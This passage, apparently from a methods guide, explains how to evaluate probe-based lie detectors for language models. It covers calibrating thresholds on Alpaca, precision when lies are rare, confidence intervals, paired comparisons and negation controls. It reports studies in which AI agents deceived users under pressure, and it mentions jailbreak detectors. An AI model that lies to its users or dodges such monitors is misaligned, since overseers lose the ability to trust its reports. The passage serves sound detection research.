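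The rule also determines how much a missed lie counts relative to a false alarm. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the share of lies missed and the share of honest answers flagged. If 1% of answers are lies, there are 99 honest answers for each lie, so one missed lie counts as much as 99 false alarms. Someone may want that trade-off, but they should choose it deliberately.

A probe trained by logistic regression has a default cut-off of 0.5 because its output looks like a probability, but 0.5 isn't always the best choice. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers for malicious prompts that were tested on datasets left out of their training. The best cut-off on the pooled results was 0.01, which raised the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, from 0.793 to 0.848. Azaria and Mitchell also had to change their cut-off.

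### The lowest expected cost

If the tester can say how bad each error is, the threshold follows from a formula. Let p be the prevalence of lies, M the cost of a missed lie and A the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost per answer = p × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − p) × false positive rate × A

The tester calculates this for each threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest result. If half of all answers are lies, as in the example, and a missed lie is ten times as bad as a false alarm, −0.35 is the best threshold. Its errors over the twenty answers are as bad as 6 false alarms, compared with 22 at 0.35 and 60 at 1.15.

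If only one answer in 100 is a lie, the order reverses. These are the costs per 100 answers, again counted in false alarms:

| Threshold | Missed lies | False alarms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.35 | 0 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| 1.15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Never flag anything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The threshold of 1.15 appears best only because none of the ten honest answers scored above it. If its true false positive rate is more than about 4%, using it is worse than having no detector. Ten answers are too few to rule that out, because on average a new honest answer will score above the highest of ten earlier ones about 9% of the time.

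In principle this is the best of the rules, because it is the only one based on what the detector is for, but it also needs the most information. The tester needs lies and honest answers like those the detector will be used on, an estimate of prevalence, and a judgment of how serious each kind of error is relative to the other. For a model that nobody has caught lying, prevalence is a guess and recall has to be measured on substitute lies, so the result is only as good as those two inputs. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with several values of p to see whether the chosen threshold changes.

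### Flagging 1% of ordinary answers

A fixed false positive rate avoids these guesses because it requires no lies at all. The tester decides what share of honest answers the detector may flag, scores a set of honest answers, and finds the score that only this share exceeds. In symbols, for a rate α,

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the honest calibration scores

In the example, a rate of 10% lets one honest answer through. The threshold is then 0.6, and recall is 0.6.

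Lie-detection researchers commonly use a rate of 1% on answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Liars' Bench does this, and so do Cooney and colleagues for all three of their trained detectors. With 1,000 calibration answers, the procedure is:

1. Have the subject model answer 1,000 Alpaca instructions with no pressure to lie.
2. Score each answer exactly as the detector will score answers in use.
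3. Sort the scores and take the eleventh highest as the threshold, so that ten answers exceed it.

Alpaca is popular for calibration because the answers are easy to collect, contain few if any lies, and give different detectors a common standard. Each model still needs its own calibration run because the scale of the scores differs between models. A detector that reads the reply to a follow-up question also needs calibration answers that include the same follow-up. Cooney and colleagues calibrated their Did-You-Lie probe this way.

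The rule controls false alarms on answers like the calibration answers, but it does not guarantee any level of recall. Even a score with no information about lying would flag 1% of those answers.

Even the 1% is only approximate. For n independent calibration answers, the standard deviation of the realised false positive rate is about

√(α × (1 − α) / n)

With α = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the true false positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 answers, the standard deviation is a full percentage point, as large as the target. If the true rate must not exceed 1%, the tester can set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores instead of the eleventh. This gives about 97% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but lowers recall. These figures assume that the answers are independent, and 1,000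 answers to variations on 50 questions contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

Calibrating the threshold on the same honest answers used to fit the direction would set it too low. In the earlier example with pure noise, 200 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the honest answers used for fitting score about one standard deviation lower than new honest answers. A threshold that flags 1% of the answers used for fitting would therefore flag about 9% of new honest answers.

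### A cut-off for tokens applied to answers

A small departure from step 2 changed a well-known result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception detector that Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe, and a lot of later work uses it as a baseline. Like Bajwa and Poesio's probes, it learns from unfinished factual statements, each paired with both an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The researchers supply the statement as the model's reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "deceptive" in place of "honest".

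A typical statement stops at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest".

In Cooney and colleagues' replication, the classifier learns from the last five tokens of the shortened statement at a single layer. It scores a new answer by averaging over all the answer's tokens except any reasoning, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold that is supposed to flag 1% of Alpaca answers.

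The original headline result was a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the calibration answers and took the 99th percentile as the threshold. But the detector compares the threshold with an answer's average score, so the code should have averaged the token scores within each answer and taken the 99th percentile of those averages. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

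Recall fell after the cut-off was corrected, which is a little surprising. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so if all answers had the same length and similar content, a token cut-off would be too high for whole answers, and correcting it would raise recall. Since recall fell, the token cut-off must have been too low, and the uncorrected detector must have flagged more than 1% of Alpaca answers.

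Differences in answer length could produce this. For example, a calibration set might contain 95 answers of 200 tokens each, in which no token scores above 1, and five answers of five tokens each, in which every token scores 3. The short answers supply only 25 of the 19,025 tokens, so the 99th percentile of all token scores is at most 1. Applying that threshold to each answer's average score flags all five short answers, a false positive rate of 5%. Reducing the rate to 1% requires raising the threshold to about 3, which misses a lie with an average score of 2 that the original threshold would have caught.

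The mistake does not affect AUROC, so AUROC would not have revealed it. The tester would have caught it by applying the finished detector to a fresh batch of Alpaca answers and counting the flags. If the share flagged is far from 1%, something is wrong with the calibration.

Long tasks can create a similar mismatch. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase, and compared what the agents told the user with a record of what they had done. They then ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% when it flagged 2%, and all of them when it flagged 5%.

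Those false alarm rates are per turn, while recall is per transcript, and transcripts averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster within transcripts, so the real figures may well be lower, though they are unlikely to be as low as 1% and 5%. Someone who reviews whole transcripts should therefore choose the threshold using the false alarm rate per transcript.

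### An AUROC of 0.936 and no lies caught

A correctly calibrated threshold can still miss every lie. The clearest example is the probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on honest and deceptive instructions. At the middle layer, it flagged none of Llama's 139 false denials of knowledge, although its AUROC on them was 0.936. Four layers earlier, the AUROC was 0.967 and the probe still flagged none.

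The ranking was good enough for a useful detector. An AUROC of A guarantees that some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least

1 − √((1 − A) / 2)

For A = 0.936 this is 0.82. The Alpaca threshold gave 0.50.

Cooney and colleagues found a milder case when they told a Qwen model to hide that it knew the user's gender. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.68 on the model's answers, but its balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold was 0.5.

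Results at a fixed threshold can also change sharply when the ranking hardly changes. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from characters who falsely deny knowing things. On the same false denials, its AUROC was 0.919 at layer 40 and 0.908 at layer 44, but its balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold dropped from 0.910 to 0.757. Even the higher figure overstates its performance, because it flagged nearly all the honest denials too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had similarly found that small changes to their own probe, such as using a different layer, could change recall a great deal. Recall at one layer and one threshold is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to report recall at neighbouring layers and thresholds too.

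### Why thresholds don't carry over

Anything that changes the activations along the direction also changes the score. Suppose a new kind of conversation adds the same vector b to every answer's activations, perhaps because of its format or subject. Then every score shifts by w · b. The ranking stays the same, but the old threshold is off by that amount.

If a new setting lowers all twenty scores by 1, the highest lie scores 1.0, so the threshold of 1.15 catches no lies, although the AUROC is still 0.85. If the setting raises every score by 1, the same threshold catches nine lies instead of four, but it also flags three of the ten honest answers instead of none. A downward shift would explain the 139 missed lies. The replies in that dataset follow a multiple-choice question and an instruction to say only whether the model knows the answer, which is quite unlike an ordinary Alpaca exchange.

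The spread of the scores can also change with answer length, because an average over a few tokens is noisier than an average over many. If token scores were independent, the averages of 50-token answers would have twice the standard deviation of those of 200-token answers. A threshold that flags 1% of the long answers would flag about 12% of the short ones, even with the same mean. Token scores within an answer are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

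The probe also flags some honest text as lying. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes trained on instruction pairs often flag fiction and role-play. The probe will therefore raise false alarms more often on a model that writes many stories for its users than it does on Alpaca.

Al Zami and colleagues tested the 1% Alpaca threshold on five Liars' Bench datasets. It flagged an average of 3% of the honest answers when they used the probe or either of the main role-play directions, and 23% when they used the direction built from answerable and unanswerable questions.

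With other kinds of detector, too, a threshold chosen on one type of text can be too strict or too loose on another. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a probe for memorised text with a threshold set to flag 10% of the Pile, a large collection of documents. The probe flagged about 10% of new text from the Pile, but 3.8% of number-heavy answers and 12.7% of chat instructions.

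The most thorough study of the problem concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then applied them to prompts from real users. A linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless real prompts, depending on the model, and a more elaborate detector flagged 12% to 27%.

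With only 200 calibration prompts, some deviation was likely, but sampling error would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Tehabsim and colleagues also calibrated the elaborate detector on equally small samples of real prompts and got fewer false alarms than with the curated ones, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Thresholds transferred better between two collections of real prompts, though still imperfectly. Part of the gap may have arisen because both detectors were built partly from other instructions in the same curated collection. That would make the calibration scores too low, for much the same reason as reusing the fitting examples does.

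Sadhu and colleagues conclude that their direction carries over to new domains but its threshold does not, so they advise keeping the direction and setting a new threshold for each domain. When they took a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations from some domains and used it in others, the false positive rate rose as high as 77% to 94%.

### Recalibrating on the setting's own honest answers

Recalibrating the threshold on honest answers from the setting where the detector will be used brings the false positive rate back to roughly the intended level. It corrects for both a shift in the scores and a change in their spread.

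The tester has to know that the calibration answers are honest. Unchecked answers from the monitored model may include lies, which push the threshold up. If 2% of the calibration answers are lies, a threshold that flags the top 1% can catch at most half of them, even if every lie scores above every honest answer. The setting can also change over time, so the monitor needs regular recalibration.

Recalibration often makes a detector look worse. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the linear probe's threshold on real prompts, the average share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 95% to 71% in one model and from 77% to 40% in another. The earlier figures were higher because the false alarm rate had been far above the stated 5%.

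With lies, the overall gain can be small. Al Zami and colleagues set separate thresholds on each dataset and compared balanced accuracy with that at the Alpaca threshold, again at layer 40:

| Direction | Alpaca threshold | Threshold set on each dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| Characters who deny knowledge | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| Widened role-play | 0.694 | 0.718 |

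Balanced accuracy understates how much a lower false positive rate helps someone running a monitor. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% removes two thirds of the false alarms but adds only 0.01 to balanced accuracy. The larger obstacle is that many lies score no higher than the top few percent of honest answers in the same dataset. No threshold can separate these, so recall stays low at strict thresholds.

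The way to fix missed lies depends on why the detector misses them. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold, and they report an example of each for the same attack, which adds a string of text to a harmful request. In Llama 3, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 on this attack and caught none of it. In Llama 2, the more elaborate detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11% of cases at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A slightly looser threshold would fix the Llama 2 detector, if the user can accept the extra false alarms, but not the Llama 3 probe.

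*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows that a new threshold can still leave many errors when a probe ranks examples poorly. Five probes for risky content had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on broad comparisons but only 0.70 to 0.86 on closely matched pairs. Choosing new thresholds with labelled, closely matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%. If a lie detector shows the same pattern, the tester needs a different direction or a different way of reading the activations.

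## Computing precision and recall when lies are rare

Suppose a tester fixes the threshold and runs the detector on 500 held-out lies and 500 held-out honest answers, and it flags 366 of the lies and 5 of the honest answers. Recall is 366/500 = 0.732, the figure Cooney and colleagues got for the Apollo probe after correcting its threshold. The false positive rate is 5/500 = 0.01, and precision is 366/371, or about 0.99.

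If the detector monitored a model that lies once in 1,000 answers, its precision would be about 0.07, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

### The prevalence formula

If the tester adds 49,000 honest answers of the same kind, lies make up 1% of the set. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but the detector now flags about 495 honest answers. Only 366 of its 861 flags are correct, so its precision is 0.43. Removing lies also lowers precision. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) illustrates this by discarding a random half of the positive examples.

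To get the general formula, let π be the prevalence of lies, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Among N answers, πN are lies and (1 − π)N are honest, so

hits = πN × R

false alarms = (1 − π)N × F

Precision is hits divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For R = 0.732 and F = 0.01, this gives:

| Prevalence of lies | Hits per 100,000 answers | False alarms per 100,000 answers | Precision |
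| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 36,600 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | 7,320 | 900 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100 | 732 | 990 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes once lies are rare, while the number of hits keeps falling in proportion to prevalence.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × R/F

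Here R/F is 73.2, so a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by about 73. If the lie rate is 1 in 1,000, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 73 to 999, which is well short of even. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, in which recall and the false positive rate also appear only as a ratio.

When lies are rare, reducing the false positive rate F usually improves precision much more than raising recall R does. If 1 in 1,000 statements is a lie, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.07 to 0.09, while cutting F to 0.001 would raise it to 0.42.

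This assumes that R and F stay the same as prevalence changes. That is reasonable if only the proportion of lies differs, but a model that rarely lies may also tell different lies from the ones in the test.

### Test sets that are half lies

A half-and-half test set works well for measuring recall because it contains plenty of lies. However, its precision doesn't predict precision where lies are rare. To estimate that, the tester should put R and F from the test into the formula with a realistic prevalence.

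Discarding answers until the test set has the expected mix wastes data. To get from 500 lies and 500 honest answers to a lie prevalence of about 1 in 100, the tester would have to discard 495 of the lies and measure recall on the other five.

In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) tested how discarding data affects the evaluation of an image classifier that detects one kind of lizard. The lizard appeared in 1 in 1,000 images. To get results for a rate of 1 in 100, they discarded random images without the lizard, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves differed noticeably between samples, although each sample had 5,000 images. The researchers recommend keeping every example and adjusting precision with the formula.

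The prevalence has to come from a separate source, and it can vary a great deal between models. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge look for deception in tasks that put agents under pressure. It found deception in 114 of 459 decisive cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 405 for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. If the detector above worked equally well on each model, its precision would be about 0.96 for Gemini and 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra.

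Those rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agents, and they include misleading omissions as well as false statements. They don't measure how often the models lie in ordinary use. That frequency is usually unknown, so it is better to report precision at several prevalences than at just one. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic axis, which makes it easy to see at what prevalence a detector stops being useful.

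### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

People have run into the same problem with the polygraph. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined its use for security screening, including at laboratories of the US Department of Energy. The report imagines 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is an AUROC. These are the expected results at two thresholds:

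| Threshold | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

At the first threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. The second threshold flags only 41 people, but it lets eight of the spies pass. Its accuracy is above 99.5%, but passing everyone would be 99.9% accurate.

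These figures are calculated, not results from real screening, and the committee thought 0.90 was better than the polygraph was likely to achieve. It concluded that polygraph screening forced an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

The committee also compared the polygraph with medical screening, where doctors can follow an imperfect first test with a more accurate one. It found no such follow-up for the polygraph and advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

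Someone monitoring a language model may have more ways to check a flagged answer, such as comparing it with a record of what the model did. Suppose a second check catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. If 1 in 1,000 answers is a lie, applying this check to the flagged answers would raise precision from 0.07 to 0.57 and lower overall recall from 0.73 to 0.66. Precision will rise less if the two checks make the same mistakes.

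### What balanced accuracy and F1 hide

A single number for comparing detectors is convenient, but the common ones can favour a detector that would be worse in use. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The next table compares the detector above with a more lenient one that catches 95% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. The last row shows a rule that flags every answer.

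| | Balanced accuracy | F1, half lies | F1, 1 in 100 | Precision, 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: R = 0.732, F = 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Lenient: R = 0.95, F = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Flag everything: R = 1, F = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Balanced accuracy ignores prevalence, so it prefers the lenient detector even at 1 in 100, where 84% of that detector's flags are wrong.

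F1 depends on prevalence, so its value means little unless the prevalence is stated. The two detectors' F1 ranking reverses between the set with 50% lies and the one with 1% lies. Brabec and colleagues show that such reversals can happen with both F1 and the area under a precision-recall curve, and they point out that someone could exploit this by choosing the class mix at which their own classifier scores best.

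F1 also ignores honest answers that the detector correctly passes, so it depends on which class counts as positive. If honest answers were the positive class, the strict detector's F1 would be 0.99 instead of 0.54 when 1 in 100 answers is a lie.

A detector can get the F1 of 0.67 in the bottom row on a balanced test set without any information about lying. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a classifier gives every example the same score, flagging everything maximises its expected F1. They also show that, when scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Whether an answer gets flagged therefore depends on the other answers in the batch.

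### What AUROC and precision-recall curves hide

AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, but it covers many thresholds that nobody would use when lies are rare. Consider two invented detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.75. The first scores half the lies above every honest answer and can't distinguish the other half from honest answers. The second produces scores that follow a bell curve for lies and another for honest answers, with equal spread. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 50% of lies and the second about 9%. If 1 in 100 answers is a lie, their precision is 0.34 and 0.08, respectively.

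A precision-recall curve would show the difference. It plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it, the AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that make the two areas easy to compare. Put the threshold at the score of each lie in turn, and let F be the false positive rate there and q the share of all answers that score higher. Then

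AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/q

AUROC gives every false positive the same weight. AUPRC divides that weight by q, the fraction of statements flagged at a given threshold. Because q is small at high thresholds, ranking mistakes among the highest scores lower AUPRC the most.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter in use, and they reject the common claim that AUPRC is better whenever one class is rare. A precision-recall curve is a good choice for a monitor that can send only the highest-scoring answers to a reviewer, because mistakes among those answers matter most. If missing a lie is much worse than raising a false alarm, low-scoring lies matter more, and AUPRC gives too much weight to mistakes among high-scoring answers.

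AUPRC can also hide poor results on part of the test. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with 5% prevalence and another with 1%, repeatedly choosing the change to the scores that most improved overall AUPRC. This favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic simulation the ranking within the 1% group got worse. A lie-detection test that pools lie-filled role-play with everyday requests that contain few lies could have the same problem, so it is safer to report results for each separately.

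The other weakness of a precision-recall curve is that it describes only one mix of lies and honest answers. A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of lies (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore barely better than chance when half the answers are lies, but a strong result when 1 in 100 are.

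A tester can redraw the precision-recall curve for another prevalence without new data by keeping each point's recall and recalculating its precision. Williams (2020) did this in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* for a simple classifier tested on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. The redrawn curve closely matched one measured with only 500 positives. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the curve for the prevalence expected in use, and for several values if that is uncertain.

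Redrawing the precision-recall curve doesn't remove sampling noise. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that measured curves are imprecise when samples are small and one class is rare. The left end of the curve may depend on the scores of just two or three honest answers.

### How much five false alarms can tell

The false positive rate of 0.01 in the example rests on only five false alarms. For k false alarms among n independent honest answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

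(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

If the detector flags 5 of 500 honest statements, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 0.4% to 2.3%. With recall fixed at 0.732 and a prevalence of 1 in 100, precision could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.63. Uncertainty in recall matters much less here. The interval for recall, based on catching 366 of 500 lies, is 0.69 to 0.77, which would move precision only between 0.41 and 0.44 if the false positive rate stayed at 1%.

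The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0.1% to 1.9% for the same false alarms, and so a precision of up to 0.85, but it is unreliable for rare events. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79% of the time with 592.

When a test produces no false alarms, the textbook confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is a single point at zero. Partly for this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise using it in small evaluations of language models and recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

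A detector that raises no false alarms in 300 honest answers could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, because a detector with that rate would raise none in 300 answers about 5% of the time. More generally, when no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. A detector with no false alarms in the 300-answer test has a measured precision of 1.00, but if its recall is 0.732 and 1 in 1,000 answers is a lie, its true precision could be as low as 0.07.

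Testing many more honest answers reduces this uncertainty. The relative error in F is roughly 1/√k for k false alarms, which is 45% for 5 false alarms and 10% for 100. Getting 100 false alarms takes about 10,000 honest answers if the false alarm rate is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest answers, the range for precision when 1 answer in 100 is a lie would narrow to 0.38 to 0.47. Honest answers are usually much easier to collect than lies, so a test set with 500 lies and 10,000 honest answers is better than one with 500 of each.

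Collecting more honest answers doesn't reduce the error caused by lies mislabelled as honest. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its own data are wrong. At that rate, mislabelled lies alone could give the example detector a measured false positive rate of about 0.5%.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to estimate prevalence from the detector's own flags. If a share s of all answers gets flagged, then

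π = (s − F) / (R − F)

When 1 in 100 answers is a lie, the example detector flags 1.72% of answers. But if the false positive rate F could be anything from 0.4% to 2.3%, that share is consistent with any prevalence of lies from zero to about 1.8%.

### When answers are not independent

The intervals above assume that answers are independent. Lie-detection tests often contain several answers to the same question, or dozens written under the same system prompt, and a detector tends to get these right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for such groups. The corrected standard error was about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 10% larger on another reading test.

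A simple way to allow for groups is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include every answer to each drawn question, as many times as the question was drawn.
3. Recalculate recall, the false positive rate and precision at the chosen prevalence, keeping the threshold fixed.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

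Suppose the 500 honest answers come from 50 questions with ten wordings each, and all five false positives come from one question. Resampling individual answers gives an interval of about 0.2% to 2% for the false positive rate. Resampling questions gives 0% to 3%, because some resamples leave out that question and others include it three times.

The right unit to resample is the largest one whose members share something that could affect the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions rather than their paraphrases, and *Telling FIBS* resamples whole episodes of an agent's work. If answers share both questions and system prompts, a tester can resample separately by question and by system prompt, then report the wider interval. If there are only ten system prompts, asking more questions under each doesn't reduce the uncertainty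 that comes from having so few prompts.

Resampling fails when a small test has no false alarms, because every resample also has none and the interval wrongly shrinks to zero. The rule of three still works if n is the number of independent groups. If the 472 Claude Opus 5 cases without judged deception were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. But the benchmark built its variants from only 257 original tasks, and using 257 as n raises the limit to about 1.2%. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors corrected for groups also produce unreliable intervals when data are scarce, and they suggest a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

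### Comparing two detectors

A comparison of two detectors should use the same answers for both, because some lies are harder to detect than others and a difference between test sets can look like a difference between detectors. The detectors' thresholds should also give the same false positive rate. Otherwise, the detector that flags more honest answers will tend to have higher recall even if it ranks answers no better.

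Suppose a second detector catches 390 of the 500 lies, for a recall of 0.78 against 0.732. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.005 to 0.101, which includes zero. But both detectors judged the same lies, so the tester can look at the ones on which they disagree. Say the second catches 42 lies that the first misses, and the first catches 18 that the second misses. If b and c are these two counts, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately

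√(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n)

The standard error of the difference is 0.015, so the interval is 0.018 to 0.078, and the second detector does appear to be better. Lies that both detectors catch or both miss no longer add noise. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two systems answer the same questions. If the lies come in groups, the tester can resample whole groups and recalculate the difference each time.

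Comparing more detectors makes a false finding more likely. Five detectors make ten pairs, and if ten independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every pair, not only the ones someone chooses to report. One of its options, Holm's method, compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

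### Figures to report

A reader who wants to know how a detector would do at another prevalence needs R and F, and enough detail to judge how uncertain they are. A report on a lie detector should state:

- the number of lies and honest answers, and how many separate questions and system prompts they came from
- what counts as one case, such as an answer, a turn or a whole transcript
- the threshold, how the tester set it, and the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes
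- recall and the false positive rate, each with a 95% interval, and the unit used for any resampling
- precision at several named prevalences, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with the range that the uncertainty in F allows
- the AUROC, together with recall at false positive rates low enough to use
- the prevalence behind any F1 score, AUPRC or precision-recall curve
- for a comparison of detectors, the paired difference with its interval and the number of comparisons made

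## Checking that the score follows lying and not something else

A score can do well on new answers, with a properly set threshold, and still measure something other than lying, such as the presence of a common phrase. To check for this, a tester needs either lies without the phrase and honest answers with it, or a comparison with something that can't be detecting lies, such as a random direction.

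### Negation and likely text

Marks and Tegmark built controls like this for true and false statements. Language models learn to predict text, and true statements are usually likelier than false ones, so an apparent truth direction might only measure how likely the text is. They reversed that relationship by adding "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that LLaMA-2-70B finds likeliest is still France, which makes the sentence false. These are the correlations between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gives it:

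| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A direction that measured only likelihood would tend to rank the negated statements backwards, so an AUROC well below 0.5 on them would be evidence against the direction as a lie detector.

They also fitted probes to likelihood itself, using passages LLaMA-13B wrote that ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes classified the plain Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those in which likely statements tend to be false. A probe fitted to facts that does well on those sets must be using something besides likelihood.

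A steering test would not have shown that the likelihood direction tracks how likely text is rather than whether it is true. This direction is the difference between the mean activations on likely and unlikely text, and adding it to a 13-billion-parameter model's activations moved the model 70% of the way towards calling false Spanish translations true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's fail the negation control. The new classifiers they trained on LLaMA 30B were 81% to 83% accurate on unfamiliar scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so these didn't ignore it entirely, but they did worse than guessing. Adding the un-negated facts and 550 negated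 statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels and only requires a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. A probe can satisfy that requirement by detecting the word "not", and theirs mostly did. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

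Besides negation, a probe might respond to whether a statement is both true and commonly believed, or both true and written in the style of Wikipedia. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that any of these would have done well on their original data. Nobody can test for every such property, so it makes sense to start with the ones that the fitting data make most likely.

### Likelihood, belief and obedience in chat

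Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests for chat models, each reversing a link between truth and something else. They write either a true or a false answer into the model's reply, and a good detector should score the false answer higher.

The likelihood test is a quiz that awards points for false answers. It follows 16 rounds of mostly false answers, which make the lie the more likely reply in every example. In the belief test, the system prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but it allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. In the obedience test, the answer to 7 + 6 must be a number in square brackets. Only the false answer, "[11]", follows this format, because the true answer is written as "(13)".

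These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe, as rebuilt for this test | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Zou and colleagues' reading vector | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
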